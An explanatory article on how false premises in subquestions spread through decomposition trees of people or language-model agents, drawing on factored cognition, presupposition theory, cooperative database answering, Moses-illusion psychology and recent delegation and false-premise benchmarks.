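# How confident answers to false-premise subquestions spread through decomposition trees

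## Decomposition trees and questions that assume something false

In a decomposition tree, a person or a program splits a hard question into subquestions, sends each one to a separate worker, and combines the answers into a final answer. The workers may split their own subquestions again, forming a tree with the original question as its root. A parent is a call that writes subquestions and combines their answers, and a subcall is a call that answers one subquestion and receives only what its parent sends. (In systems made of language-model agents, the parent is usually called the orchestrator and the subcall an executor or subagent.) The branching factor is the number of subquestions per parent, and the depth is the number of levels below the root.

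Because the subcall gets so little context, a parent call that has a fact wrong can include the mistake in a subquestion and get back a plausible answer that assumes it is true. The parent then uses that answer in its own, and every parent above it may do the same.

### Factored cognition

Ought, a research non-profit, worked on such trees under the name factored cognition and described its design in talks in the spring of 2018. A person in a workspace gets one question and a short time, such as fifteen minutes, to make progress on it. They can send subquestions to other people, each in a new workspace, and divide a budget among them. Workspaces exchange only questions and answers. Ought isolated them deliberately, because short sessions with a new person each time prevent anyone from building up unrecorded understanding, so all the reasoning is written down. Ought planned to record what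 people did in these workspaces and train models to do the same.

Messages of a sentence or two cannot hold much, so the design also has pointers, which are links to objects too large to paste in. In Ought's example, the parent asks the subquestion "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X" and sends a pointer to the book. The question assumes that the protagonist crashed the car. If somebody else was driving, a worker could find that out from the book, but without the pointer they would have only the question to go on.

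Alignment researchers had a particular reason to want this, because the usual way to train an AI system rewards its results without observing how it reaches them. Whether a system is aligned, meaning that it is trying to do what its makers intend, depends on how it makes decisions. Ought proposed supervising the system's thinking in steps small enough for a person to inspect and approve. A bad outcome could then happen only through a series of steps that people had approved. The talk called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better place to start.

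HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of the tree. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Nobody could build this, but it gives researchers a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after an enormous amount of careful thought, and trained systems can try to approximate it. Unlimited labour does not remove the problem of false assumptions, because each copy starts with only Hugh's general knowledge and the text of one question, and Hugh can write a question that assumes something false.

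### The county's two bridges

In an invented example, a county has money to repair one of two bridges this year and asks which it should repair first. The parent, which has read a long file, splits this root question into subquestions about traffic, cost and condition. One subquestion is "Why did the 2021 inspection find corrosion on the North Bridge?" The inspection found corrosion on the South Bridge, not the North Bridge.

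The subcall receives only that sentence. It answers that the likely cause is road salt, which is reasonable for a road bridge in a county with cold winters. The parent infers that the salt will do more damage to the North Bridge every winter, so it recommends repairing that bridge first, even though the South Bridge is the one rusting.

Suppose a reviewer checks the record one workspace at a time, as in the alignment argument. The subquestion is relevant to the root, the explanation is plausible, and the recommendation follows from the information in the parent's workspace. The reviewer would have to open the inspection report to find the mistake, but nothing in either workspace gives a reason to do that. Approving each small step provides less assurance than it seems to if the reviewer checks only the reasoning and accepts the facts assumed in the question.

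### What a question presupposes

The bridge question has a false presupposition, a problem philosophers first worked out for statements. Bertrand Russell had held that "The king of France is wise", said when France has no king, is false because part of what it says is that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson disagreed in his 1950 paper "On Referring". He thought we would not answer "That is false" but something more like "You must be under a misapprehension", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* entry recounts. On his view, the question whether the remark is true or false "simply does not arise", a line quoted by Simons (2010) in *Presupposing*.

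Strawson's 1952 book, *Introduction to Logical Theory*, gave a fuller account that also covered sentences such as "All John's children are asleep", which presupposes that John has children. Stalnaker (1975), in *Presuppositions*, credits the book with what had become the standard definition, that one sentence presupposes another if the second must be true for the first to have a truth value.

Linguists have mostly given up that definition because, as Simons notes, it is doubtful that a failed presupposition always leaves a sentence without a truth value. Stalnaker himself wanted to explain presupposition partly by what speakers believe, intend and expect. On his account, it is mainly people who presuppose things, by treating them as shared background. The dispute doesn't affect whether the bridge question is defective. The idea of shared background is still useful here, because a parent and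 a subcall have almost no shared background beyond general knowledge and whatever the parent wrote down.

A statement's presuppositions survive when it becomes a question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* entry (2011), "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still presupposes that there is a knave and that there were tarts. The classic definition for questions comes from a 1976 book by Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, which the encyclopedia's *Questions* entry summarises. A question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer.

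By this test, the bridge question has at least three presuppositions: that there is a North Bridge, that there was an inspection in 2021, and that the inspection found corrosion on that bridge. The first two are true, but the third is false, which is enough to make this a false-premise question. Ordinary words can introduce presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists names, descriptions that start with "the", verbs such as "know" and "stop", and clauses with "before" or "after", and says that this is only a small sample. So nearly every subquestion in a tree presupposes something. Most of these presuppositions are true, which is part of why the false ones are hard to notice.

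### Direct and corrective answers

Belnap and Steel also distinguished two sorts of reply. A direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". It need not be true. "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" is a direct answer to the question of who was President that year, and a wrong one. A corrective answer denies a presupposition instead. If someone asks whether there was a quorum at the meeting, yes and no are the direct answers, while "The meeting did not take place" is corrective. "Road salt" is a direct answer to the bridge question. "The 2021 inspection found no corrosion on the North Bridge" would have been a corrective one. (A subcall can also return a conditional answer, which is a direct answer together with the assumptions it depends on.)

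Any account of conversation has to allow replies that correct a question instead of answering it. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* makes this point with the question "Why did Zeke cheat on his Logic exam?" If only direct answers are allowed, a hearer who knows that Zeke is innocent has nothing to say. A subcall whose output has only an answer field is similarly limited.

Computer scientists ran into the problem when they let people query databases in English. S. Jerrold Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* examines questions whose askers presume something false. One of its examples is "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" Any reply that names a day entails that John takes weekly piano lessons. In general, each direct answer to a question entails the question's presuppositions. In the tree, the subcall's full answer is that road salt caused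 the corrosion that the 2021 inspection found on the North Bridge, so the answer repeats the parent's mistake.

Kaplan held that a cooperative respondent who notices a false presumption has to correct it, and that staying silent "will implicitly confirm the questioner's presumption". The rule works between people because the person answering often knows enough to notice the error. A subcall that has never seen the inspection report doesn't, so its silence is not evidence about the North Bridge, and the parent makes a mistake if it treats that silence as evidence.

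Even a true answer can mislead. In an exchange Kaplan invented, a user asks a typical query system which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977 and receives an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system replies no. It then gives the number who passed as zero. Every reply is correct, but the user learns that the course did not run that term only after asking whether it did. Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling.

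His own program, CO-OP, did better with a fairly simple method. It turned each query into a graph of the sets the user mentioned and the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" mentions students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. If the query returned nothing, the program ran the connected parts of the graph as separate queries to see whether any of them also returned nothing. If the database had no linguistics courses, the user would read "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None". The method needed a lexicon and the database, but no other knowledge of universities. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) describes the system in Kaplan's 1982 article as portable for the same reason, since the cooperative part did not depend on the database's subject.

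CO-OP had two advantages that a subcall in a decomposition tree usually lacks. It could search the entire database, so it could check a doubtful presumption immediately. An empty result also served as a warning that a presumption might be false. A language model seldom produces such a warning when asked a why-question, because it can nearly always generate some explanation, even if the premise is false.

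### False premises, unknown answers and wrong answers

The bridge error is distinct from other ways of getting a question wrong. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives "How many eyes does the sun have?" as an example of a false-premise question, because asking for the number assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, because it mentions the same false idea without assuming it, and "no" is a correct direct answer. Similarly, the parent could reasonably have asked, "Did the 2021 inspection find corrosion on the North Bridge?"

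Other subquestions assume nothing false, but the answer isn't available. Suppose one is how many millimetres of steel the South Bridge has lost. There is a true answer, but the inspectors may never have measured it. The right reply is that the answer isn't in the file. Hu and colleagues observe that most unanswerable questions in older question-answering benchmarks are like this, because the supplied text lacks the necessary information.

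A subcall can also give a wrong answer to a question that assumes nothing false. Suppose the parent asks which bridge the inspection found corrosion on, and the subcall misreads the report and names the North Bridge. If the parent then asks why the North Bridge corroded, the wrong answer becomes a false premise of that question.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. More documents or a new measurement would settle the unknown thickness. Comparing replies from several subcalls might well expose the misreading. But if ten subcalls each received only the question about the North Bridge, they would probably all explain how salt attacks steel, and their agreement would not show which bridge it was.

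### Where the error could stop

An engineer in the county's office who was given the same question could pull the inspection report and see the words "South Bridge", or phone whoever wrote the question and ask what they had been reading. Both checks use information outside the question, and the subcall can make neither unless the people who built the tree have provided for it. A pointer to the report would allow the first check. For the second, Ought mentioned clarifying questions as an action that some versions of the design might include, but they were not part of the basic version.

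The limits apply to people as well as to models. In a workspace with fifteen minutes and no report, the engineer could only answer or reply that she cannot confirm the corrosion. So part of the problem comes from the tree's layout, regardless of how readily a given model accepts a false premise. Sending every subcall the whole file would help, but it would lose some of the benefits of small workspaces. Ought thought short messages were easier to automate and safer against one class of security weakness, but still guessed that the right amount of detail was somewhat more than in its own examples.

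The parent's first chance to stop the error is when it writes the subquestion. It has the file and could look up the inspection before sending anything, but it has no particular reason to, since it has already assumed what the inspection found.

When answering, a subcall with a pointer to the report could correct the false premise, and one without it could at least flag the corrosion as an unverified assumption.

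The parent has another chance to catch the false assumption when it combines the answers, and the other branches may help. If the subcall on traffic mentions that lorries have had to avoid the South Bridge since inspectors found rust there, the parent can look into the conflict with the answer about road salt. If no other answer mentions corrosion, nothing contradicts the one about road salt.

The last chance to catch the mistake comes higher in the tree, where answers are combined again. Suppose the bridge question was a subquestion of a root question about how the county should spend its whole capital budget. The call at the top receives a one-line recommendation to repair the North Bridge first, perhaps with a cost attached. By then, the inspection, the salt and the year 2021 may all be missing, and they are most of what a careful reader would need to find the mistake.

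## How false premises get into subquestions

The parent in the bridge example had the inspection report in its file and still wrote "North Bridge" where the report had "South". False premises also get into subquestions in more regular ways than a slip like this. The form of a question can commit the parent to something it never checked. The parent can add a detail from memory that the user did not give. A subcall can also return a wrong answer, which the parent then writes into the next subquestion.

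### The wording of the question

Suppose a program is checking the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, and it turns the claim into questions. One might be "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", an example from *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025). The question presupposes that some Bollywood film won, which is the claim being checked. It also presupposes that there were Oscars in 1928, but the first were awarded in 1929. A subcall that accepts these presuppositions will look for a film title.

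Someone who asks a question with "which", "who", "when" or "why" wants one missing piece and takes the rest as given. So a parent that starts from a statement, such as a claim or a sentence in its file, can produce a loaded question by replacing one phrase with a question word. Asking "Did any film win?" instead of "Which film won?" avoids assuming that one did, but if the answer is yes, the parent has to ask again to get the title.

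Roy Dipta and Ferraro read questions that models had written and found that some took unverified facts for granted. A model could in principle avoid this while splitting up a claim, but the models did not do so consistently. The researchers added a separate step that rewrites questions to remove their presuppositions.

People also put doubtful premises into search queries. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) examined 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a large collection of real queries. For 30 of them, both annotators attributed the lack of an answer to a presupposition they could not verify. One user had asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars is not publicly traded and has no symbol. The question word introduced the doubtful presupposition in 19 of the 30 cases and the word "the" in 10. Only one came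 from a factive verb, a verb like "discover" that presupposes whatever follows it. The annotators checked each question against a single Wikipedia article, so some of the 30 presuppositions may have been true. The questions were also written by people, so the counts are only a rough guide to what a model would write.

A labelling guide in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) marks "When did the CEO admit the fraud?" as loaded because it presupposes both a fraud and an admission. The guide accepts "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" because that question assumes little more than that the book exists. Both questions have the same form, so grammar doesn't separate the dangerous questions from the harmless ones. The CEO question is risky because a parent could easily write it after reading only that somebody had accused the CEO.

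### Details added from memory

A subcall starts with an empty context, so whoever builds the tree usually tells the parent to write subquestions that make sense on their own. In an experiment in *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) told orchestrators to "Make sure each subproblem is self-contained". If the user has supplied only a title, any details the parent adds to identify the work more fully must come from its own recall, which may be wrong.

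Single agents also rely on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined agents that search the web and found that more than half of their queries came from the model's hypotheses rather than from leads in the pages it had retrieved. When the researchers removed the evidence that supported the right answers, the agents did worse than models without search.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested whether an orchestrator that delegates searches to executors is more accurate than one agent that does all the searching. They compared four setups. In the first, a model answered without tools. In the second, a single agent could search the web and open pages. In the third, called forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send every part of the task to an executor that could search. In the fourth, called optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer a part itself if it was confident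 of the answer. The orchestrator and executors were copies of the same model. Each executor began with a fresh context and returned only its final answer to the orchestrator.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each prompt asked for several separate facts of one type: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the launch years of four products that had won a design award. The researchers made two versions of each dataset. One used facts from 2021 or earlier, before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data ended). The other used facts from 2025 and 2026, which the models could not have learned in training. This table gives the average accuracy across models and datasets.

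| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation did not lower scores on average for familiar facts, but it lowered them by nine points for unfamiliar ones. This happened even though the executors had the same search tools as the single agent and could run more searches in total. For five books, the single agent could make ten searches, while an orchestrator could make ten calls to executors with two searches each. Scores on unfamiliar facts were slightly lower still when delegation was optional, because orchestrators then answered 21% of items from memory and sometimes got them wrong. For instance, gpt-oss-120b dated *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 when delegation was optional, but found the correct year, 2018, when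 it had to delegate.

Results varied a lot around the averages. Qwen3 did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons, and Claude gained a little from delegating on recent growth rates. GPT-5 was the strongest single agent and lost the most from delegating. On recent books, its score fell from 0.91 alone to 0.60 with forced delegation and 0.52 with optional delegation.

To see what the orchestrators were adding, the researchers had another language model compare the first subquestion about each book with the user's request, which listed titles without saying they were books. Orchestrators often added a medium, such as a novel, a film or a song. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named a medium in as many as 98% of its subquestions about the older books, and 93% of the media it named were right. For books published after its cutoff, 6% were right. Under optional delegation,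 accuracy fell from 76% for the older books to 4% for those published after the cutoff.

The other orchestrators did badly on new books too. Under forced delegation, the share of correct media dropped from 69% to 22% for Qwen3, from 58% to 21% for gpt-oss-120b and from 64% to zero for Claude. Every author an orchestrator added to a new book was wrong. These percentages cover only the subquestions in which the model added something, so a zero can come from just a few cases. GPT-5 added authors much less often when it didn't recognise a title, but it kept guessing at other details.

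### A song and a film

One of the new books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The executor correctly answered 2015, but the final answer to the user's question was wrong.

That subquestion contains no false premise. The song exists, Lord Huron recorded it, and 2015 is a correct direct answer. The parent wrongly interpreted the user's title as referring to the song, but the message doesn't mention that interpretation, so even an executor that checked every presupposition would have found nothing to correct. To catch the mistake, it would have needed the user's original request, or at least a note that the interpretation was a guess.

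The other case is closer to the bridge question. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5 generated a subquestion about the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with exactly that title. The phrase presupposes that such a film exists. The book appeared three times in the executor's search results, which was evidence that the parent needed something else. The executor still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that as its final answer.

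As a single agent, GPT-5 dated 91% of the new books correctly from the same list and wording, even though a bare title is ambiguous and "release year" suggests a film or a song more than a book. It also guessed the medium, and when it added one to its first search for a new book, it was right 63% of the time. But a single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel can notice the mismatch, because it has the user's list, its own guess and the search results in one context, whereas delegation puts the guess and the contrary evidence in separate contexts.

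### What came back from the executors

An orchestrator could still have caught these errors by doubting the answers. Stojanovska and colleagues counted an answer as challenged if the orchestrator questioned or rejected it, even if it then used the answer anyway. Orchestrators challenged 2.6% of answers about older facts and 3.2% of answers about newer ones. More often, they sent the same task out again, 6.6% of the time for older facts and 8.6% for newer ones. A second executor that gets the same distorted question will probably look for the same song.

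Orchestrators rarely challenged correct answers (0.3% before the cutoff and 0.2% after), but when they did, they could let their own memory override good evidence. In one case, an executor running gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators were much less selective about sending tasks out again, which they did for 6.4% of correct answers before the cutoff and 8.8% after.

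The executors also ran into errors that the orchestrators could not see. In the single-agent setup, 13% of attempts to open a page ended in a 403 error, meaning the website refused access, compared with 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, against 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional. This comparison is rough because the affected items were not the same in each setup. A single agent receives the error directly and can try another site, while an orchestrator learns of it only if the executor reports it. In one growth-rate task, the orchestrator told an executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the executor's visit. The executor did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block, on the false assumption that the site was available.

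Blocked pages also affect the averages. The largest loss in the experiment was GPT-5's on recent growth rates, where accuracy fell from 0.89 when it worked alone to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. A country's name is hard to confuse with a song's, so invented details are unlikely to explain much of that loss. The nine-point gap between the single agent and forced delegation therefore includes every kind of delegation error, and the experiment does not show how much of it comes from false premises. The evidence for false premises comes from the accuracy of the added details and from individual cases.

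Two changes to the prompts helped little. When the researchers told executors to report pages they could not open, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates rose from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation, still far below 0.89. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62, respectively. When they told agents not to repeat equivalent searches, the share of repeats fell slightly for Qwen3 and rose slightly for GPT-5.

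Neither change targeted the invented details, and Stojanovska and colleagues doubt that a simple ban on adding details from memory would work. Such details often help. In another task, an orchestrator correctly added that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley, which led the executor to the right book. An orchestrator limited to what the user said would lose helpful details like this along with the wrong guesses.

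Leaving information out of a subcall can also introduce errors, because the subcall may fill the gap with a guess. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, describes an orchestrator running Opus 4.8, a newer model than any in the delegation experiment. The orchestrator was building a tool to review contracts and did not give its coding subagent the name of the field that held the file. The subagent wrote code that tried three plausible names, all wrong, so the finished tool never read the contract.

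The results of *Lost in Delegation* may not apply to the successors of the four models tested. The samples of new facts were also small, with only 100 recent books, although GPT-5's losses on those books were too large to attribute to chance. The experiment had only one level of delegation, so it cannot show how errors grow over several levels.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated company where eleven agents could pass work along a chain. The agent that maintained the company's knowledge base did considerably better when it was first in the chain than when it came later. In later positions, its failures often began with content that was already missing or wrong when the agent received it. Yu and colleagues do not separate false statements from missing ones, so their result supports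 the general point about hand-offs more than the specific one about premises.

### Wrong answers that become premises

The books in those lists were unrelated, so a wrong date for one could not affect the rest. Many questions, however, have parts that depend on each other. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) gives the example "Which university did the author of The Hobbit attend?" A system first asks who wrote *The Hobbit*, finds a page about Peter Jackson, who directed the films, and records him as the author instead of J. R. R. Tolkien. Its next subquestion is "Which university did Peter Jackson attend?", and it takes an answer from pages it retrieves about Jackson's education. As with the bridges, a checker that looks only at this step may find nothing wrong.

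Many systems do this substitution on purpose. In *D²Plan* (2026), a prompt gives a model the original question and the answers so far, and tells it to update a later subquestion, "making it self-contained". The model has to put in a name because a search tool can't use a phrase like "the author from step 1". If the name is wrong, the rewriting removes the best clue to the error. Many subcalls would recognise the false statement in "Which university did Peter Jackson, the author of The Hobbit, attend?", but the rewritten subquestion leaves out "the author of The Hobbit". The model doing the rewriting sees the original question and could notice the error, but the prompt tells it to output only the updated subquestion, which leaves no room for an objection.

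Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors in *Omanic*, for which they wrote 967 four-step questions. One asks which political party was founded N years before 1968 in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*, where N is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates. The first three steps give Bernard Shaw, Ireland and 35, so the last subquestion becomes "In Ireland, which political party was founded 35 years before 1968?" The answer is Fine Gael. A model that miscounts the committees will look for a party founded in the wrong year.

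Gu and colleagues ran the steps once with the correct earlier answers filled in and once with the models' own. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time with their own earlier answers, 4.7 points more than with the correct ones. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the fourth step itself rather than from earlier mistakes.

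The increase is smaller than the *Hobbit* example might suggest. The models got roughly one in eight of the earlier steps wrong, so plenty of chains must have reached the last step with a bad input. The multiple-choice format probably reduced the effect, because a model given the wrong year still had Fine Gael among its four options. A subcall in a decomposition tree usually has to answer without being given options.

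Some systems seem fairly good at stopping such errors from spreading. *Hi-Q* (2026) describes a program that answers multi-step questions from a fixed collection of documents. Its developers had it split each of 1,000 questions in several ways and then choose the answer by vote. Voting helped only a little, though it should have helped a lot if one bad split at the top often ruined the result. They concluded that early errors rarely survive, because a subquestion that the documents cannot answer is marked "unresolved" and no wrong value enters the chain. But the alternative splits may also have shared the same mistakes, which voting would not correct.

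An "unresolved" reply also depends on the documents containing no answer. That reply would have been a good result for *The Calamity Club*, where the executor found no film and guessed. But the question about Lord Huron's song has a correct answer that is easy to find, so the search would succeed and return 2015 to the parent.

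## Why the subcall answers instead of objecting

The executor found no film called *The Calamity Club*, but it guessed a year instead of saying so. A subcall might not object to a false premise for three different reasons, and the bridge question can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the local paper reported the 2021 inspection, but the model answering the subquestion never learned about it. The model then lacks the knowledge to recognize that the premise is false. Now suppose the model did learn that the inspectors found rust on the South Bridge, and would answer correctly if asked which bridge was rusting. If it still explains the North Bridge's corrosion, it has failed to use what it learned. In the original example, the inspection report is only in the parent's file, so the model could not detect the false premise however much general knowledge it had.

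A better-informed model or a search tool would help when the subcall doesn't know enough to spot the false premise, but neither would give it access to the report in the parent's file. When the model already knows the premise is false, different instructions might be enough. Most tests of false-premise questions measure how often a model accepts the premise without establishing why, so the reasons have to be inferred from how each test was set up.

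### Accommodation

People in conversation normally go along with a premise. The philosopher David Lewis explained how this works in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) by comparing conversation to baseball. On his account, a conversation has a score, which includes what the participants currently take for granted. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, because he needed four, and his walking doesn't change the count. The score of a conversation, however, tends to change so that whatever somebody says becomes acceptable. If a colleague says "All Fred's children are asleep" to someone who has never heard of Fred's children, the listener just starts taking for granted that Fred has children.

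Lewis called this accommodation. The presuppositions that a remark needs "straightway come into existence, provided that nobody objects". This creates a shared assumption, not a fact, so Fred may still be childless. Accommodation is useful because people usually know about the things they mention, and conversation would be very slow if they had to establish each one first. It is also a sensible default for a subcall, since most of what subquestions presuppose is true.

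Lewis's condition matters more in a tree than in a conversation. If someone mentions the king of France to a group, anyone in it can object that France has no king. In a tree, only the subcall receives its parent's question, so if it does not object, the assumption stands.

Lewis said that the rule holds only "within certain limits" but did not say what they are. In MIT lecture notes on Lewis, the lecturer asks whether people follow the rule only when they have no belief on the matter, or also give up beliefs they already hold. Someone who knows nothing about Fred has no belief to give up, and neither does a subcall that has never seen the inspection report. A subcall that knows the South Bridge was the rusty one would have to set that knowledge aside to answer, but experiments on people suggest that it might do so instead of objecting.

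### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although they know that Noah took them. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this in 1981, and others later named it the Moses illusion. The two psychologists warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Participants still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time across four such questions, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. The Conversation reports that 80% missed the error in the Moses question and then correctly answered a question about who took the animals on the Ark.

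In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked participants whether each was true or false. Participants no longer had to look for a number, and the wrong name was more prominent. They missed the error less often than before, but still 26.5% of the time.

*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that reviews two decades of these experiments, rejects the explanation that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think was meant. Lynne Reder and her colleagues had told some participants to ignore any wrong names and others to watch for them. Those watching for errors were slower and less accurate than those ignoring them, although watching should have been easy if people noticed the errors anyway.

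Whether people notice an error depends heavily on where it sits in the sentence. In a French experiment that Büttner describes, 9.2% of responses missed the error when the sentence began "It was Moses who took", and 34.1% missed it when the sentence began "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took". A why-question always puts its premise in the less noticeable position. "Why did the 2021 inspection find corrosion on the North Bridge?" draws attention to the cause of the corrosion rather than to which bridge was corroded.

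People also miss errors that fit the setting. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. In the results Büttner tabulates, 73% to 93% of participants noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the accident involved bicycles, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash, probably because people associate plane crashes with burials. They associate inspections and corrosion with bridges at least as strongly.

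*Memory and the Moses illusion* reports an experiment in which people caught more of these errors when the errors were more common. In a tree where most subquestions are sound, a human worker would have little reason to be on guard.

These findings apply to trees with human workers, such as the ones Ought designed, but they aren't direct evidence about language models, which may miss errors for other reasons. They also show that knowing a fact and using it to check a question are separate abilities. A researcher can test a model for both by asking it about a claim directly, then asking it a question that takes the claim for granted, and comparing the answers.

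### The same claim in stronger words

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) makes this comparison with about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge. It puts each claim into five queries that take it for granted more and more strongly. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, the mildest query asks the model to verify whether it is. The second says that the claim has come to the user's attention and asks for more. The third calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence, the fourth asks for help writing an article to confirm it, and the last demands a report confirming it.

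Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim. This table gives the share of responses that disagreed with false claims, for three of the models with reasoning switched on.

| What the query does with the claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it is true | 84.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Mentions it tentatively and asks for more | 79.2% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
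| Calls it accepted and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 70.3% | 61.4% | 50.2% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 63.3% | 29.6% |

Every row uses the same claims, so missing knowledge cannot explain why a model's accuracy falls. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16.0% of false claims when asked neutrally and 23.6% when the query called them accepted. This suggests that roughly a third of its failures on the second query came from not using knowledge it had, and most of the rest from lacking it. For GPT-OSS 20B, unused knowledge accounted for about two fifths of the failures. These figures are rough because they compare averages instead of following each claim from one query to the next.

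The last two rows are less relevant to decomposition trees. A model that writes a report confirming a falsehood is partly following instructions, but a typical subquestion asks for information, as the third query does.

Stronger wording raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on true claims from 80.3% with the neutral query to 91.4% with the demand for a report. So the wording pushed the model towards agreement whether or not the claim was true. The model's agreement is therefore weak evidence for a premise that the question already assumes.

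Reasoning before answering raised overall accuracy slightly, by 2 to 11 points depending on the model. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 failures by GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57%, the reasoning included expressions of uncertainty, but the model still supported the false claim. Another 43% involved selectively presented evidence or misrepresented facts. A parent normally receives only a subcall's final answer, so it would not receive the doubts in the reasoning.

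### Premises that are harder to check

Early tests used premises that almost anyone could reject. FalseQA, a 2023 collection, asks how many eyes the sun has and what the most common colour of human wings is. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) points out that newer models handle such questions easily. CREPE, another 2023 collection, took its questions from Reddit, including one about how power plants store current.

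For their own test, Shafiei and colleagues wrote 700 questions in which the false premise appears only after a step of reasoning. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. She first carried it in Rio in 2016, and no Iranian won that class there. One of the wrong options is Hassan Yazdani, who won gold in Rio in the 74 kg class. Each question has three wrong options, and the only correct choice is "I do not know".

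Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" 46% of the time, the highest rate among six models tested in February 2025. GPT-4o chose it 23% of the time and a small DeepSeek model 5%. Picking at random would give 25%, so most of the models favored the plausible names. Even 46% may overstate how often the model noticed a problem with the question, since it can choose "I do not know" just because it doesn't know the answer.

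Decomposition could help here. The first subquestion would probably be when Nemati carried the flag, and the second would be which Iranian won the 125 kg class in Rio. The second still has a false premise, but a subcall with a search tool could check it against one list of medallists. These models are also well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current subcall would do.

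Some false-premise questions are about things that do not exist, so a model has no facts about them to recall. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (August 2026) tested the small on-device model that Apple provides to app developers. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, for example about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of them, each time stating a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined or challenged the premise in the rest.

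The size of Apple's model, about three billion parameters, does not explain this. Three other models of about the same size invented answers to 26.4%, 12.7% and 7.3% of the same questions. Apple's model also wasn't simply answering every request, because it refused 18% of harmless requests for summaries. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Apple's model ran on a laptop with a fixed output format and the others ran on a hosted service. But gaps this large suggest that what a model does when it has no information depends a lot on how its developers built and trained it.

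### When the evidence is in the prompt

When the prompt contains the evidence against a premise, a lack of information can't explain why a model goes along with it. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. Each prompt contained records about the user and the available items. In one example, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the records do not include type sizes, so a model that recommends a book anyway has to invent its type size.

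The 11 models detected 51.5% of the flaws on average, without being prompted to look for them. Two older Llama models lowered the average, scoring 22.7% and 19.1%. The other nine scored between 53.8% and 60.0%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest. Detection was the main difficulty. When models did detect a flaw, they were usually good at identifying what it was and responding suitably, scoring on average 0.84 and 0.79 out of 1.

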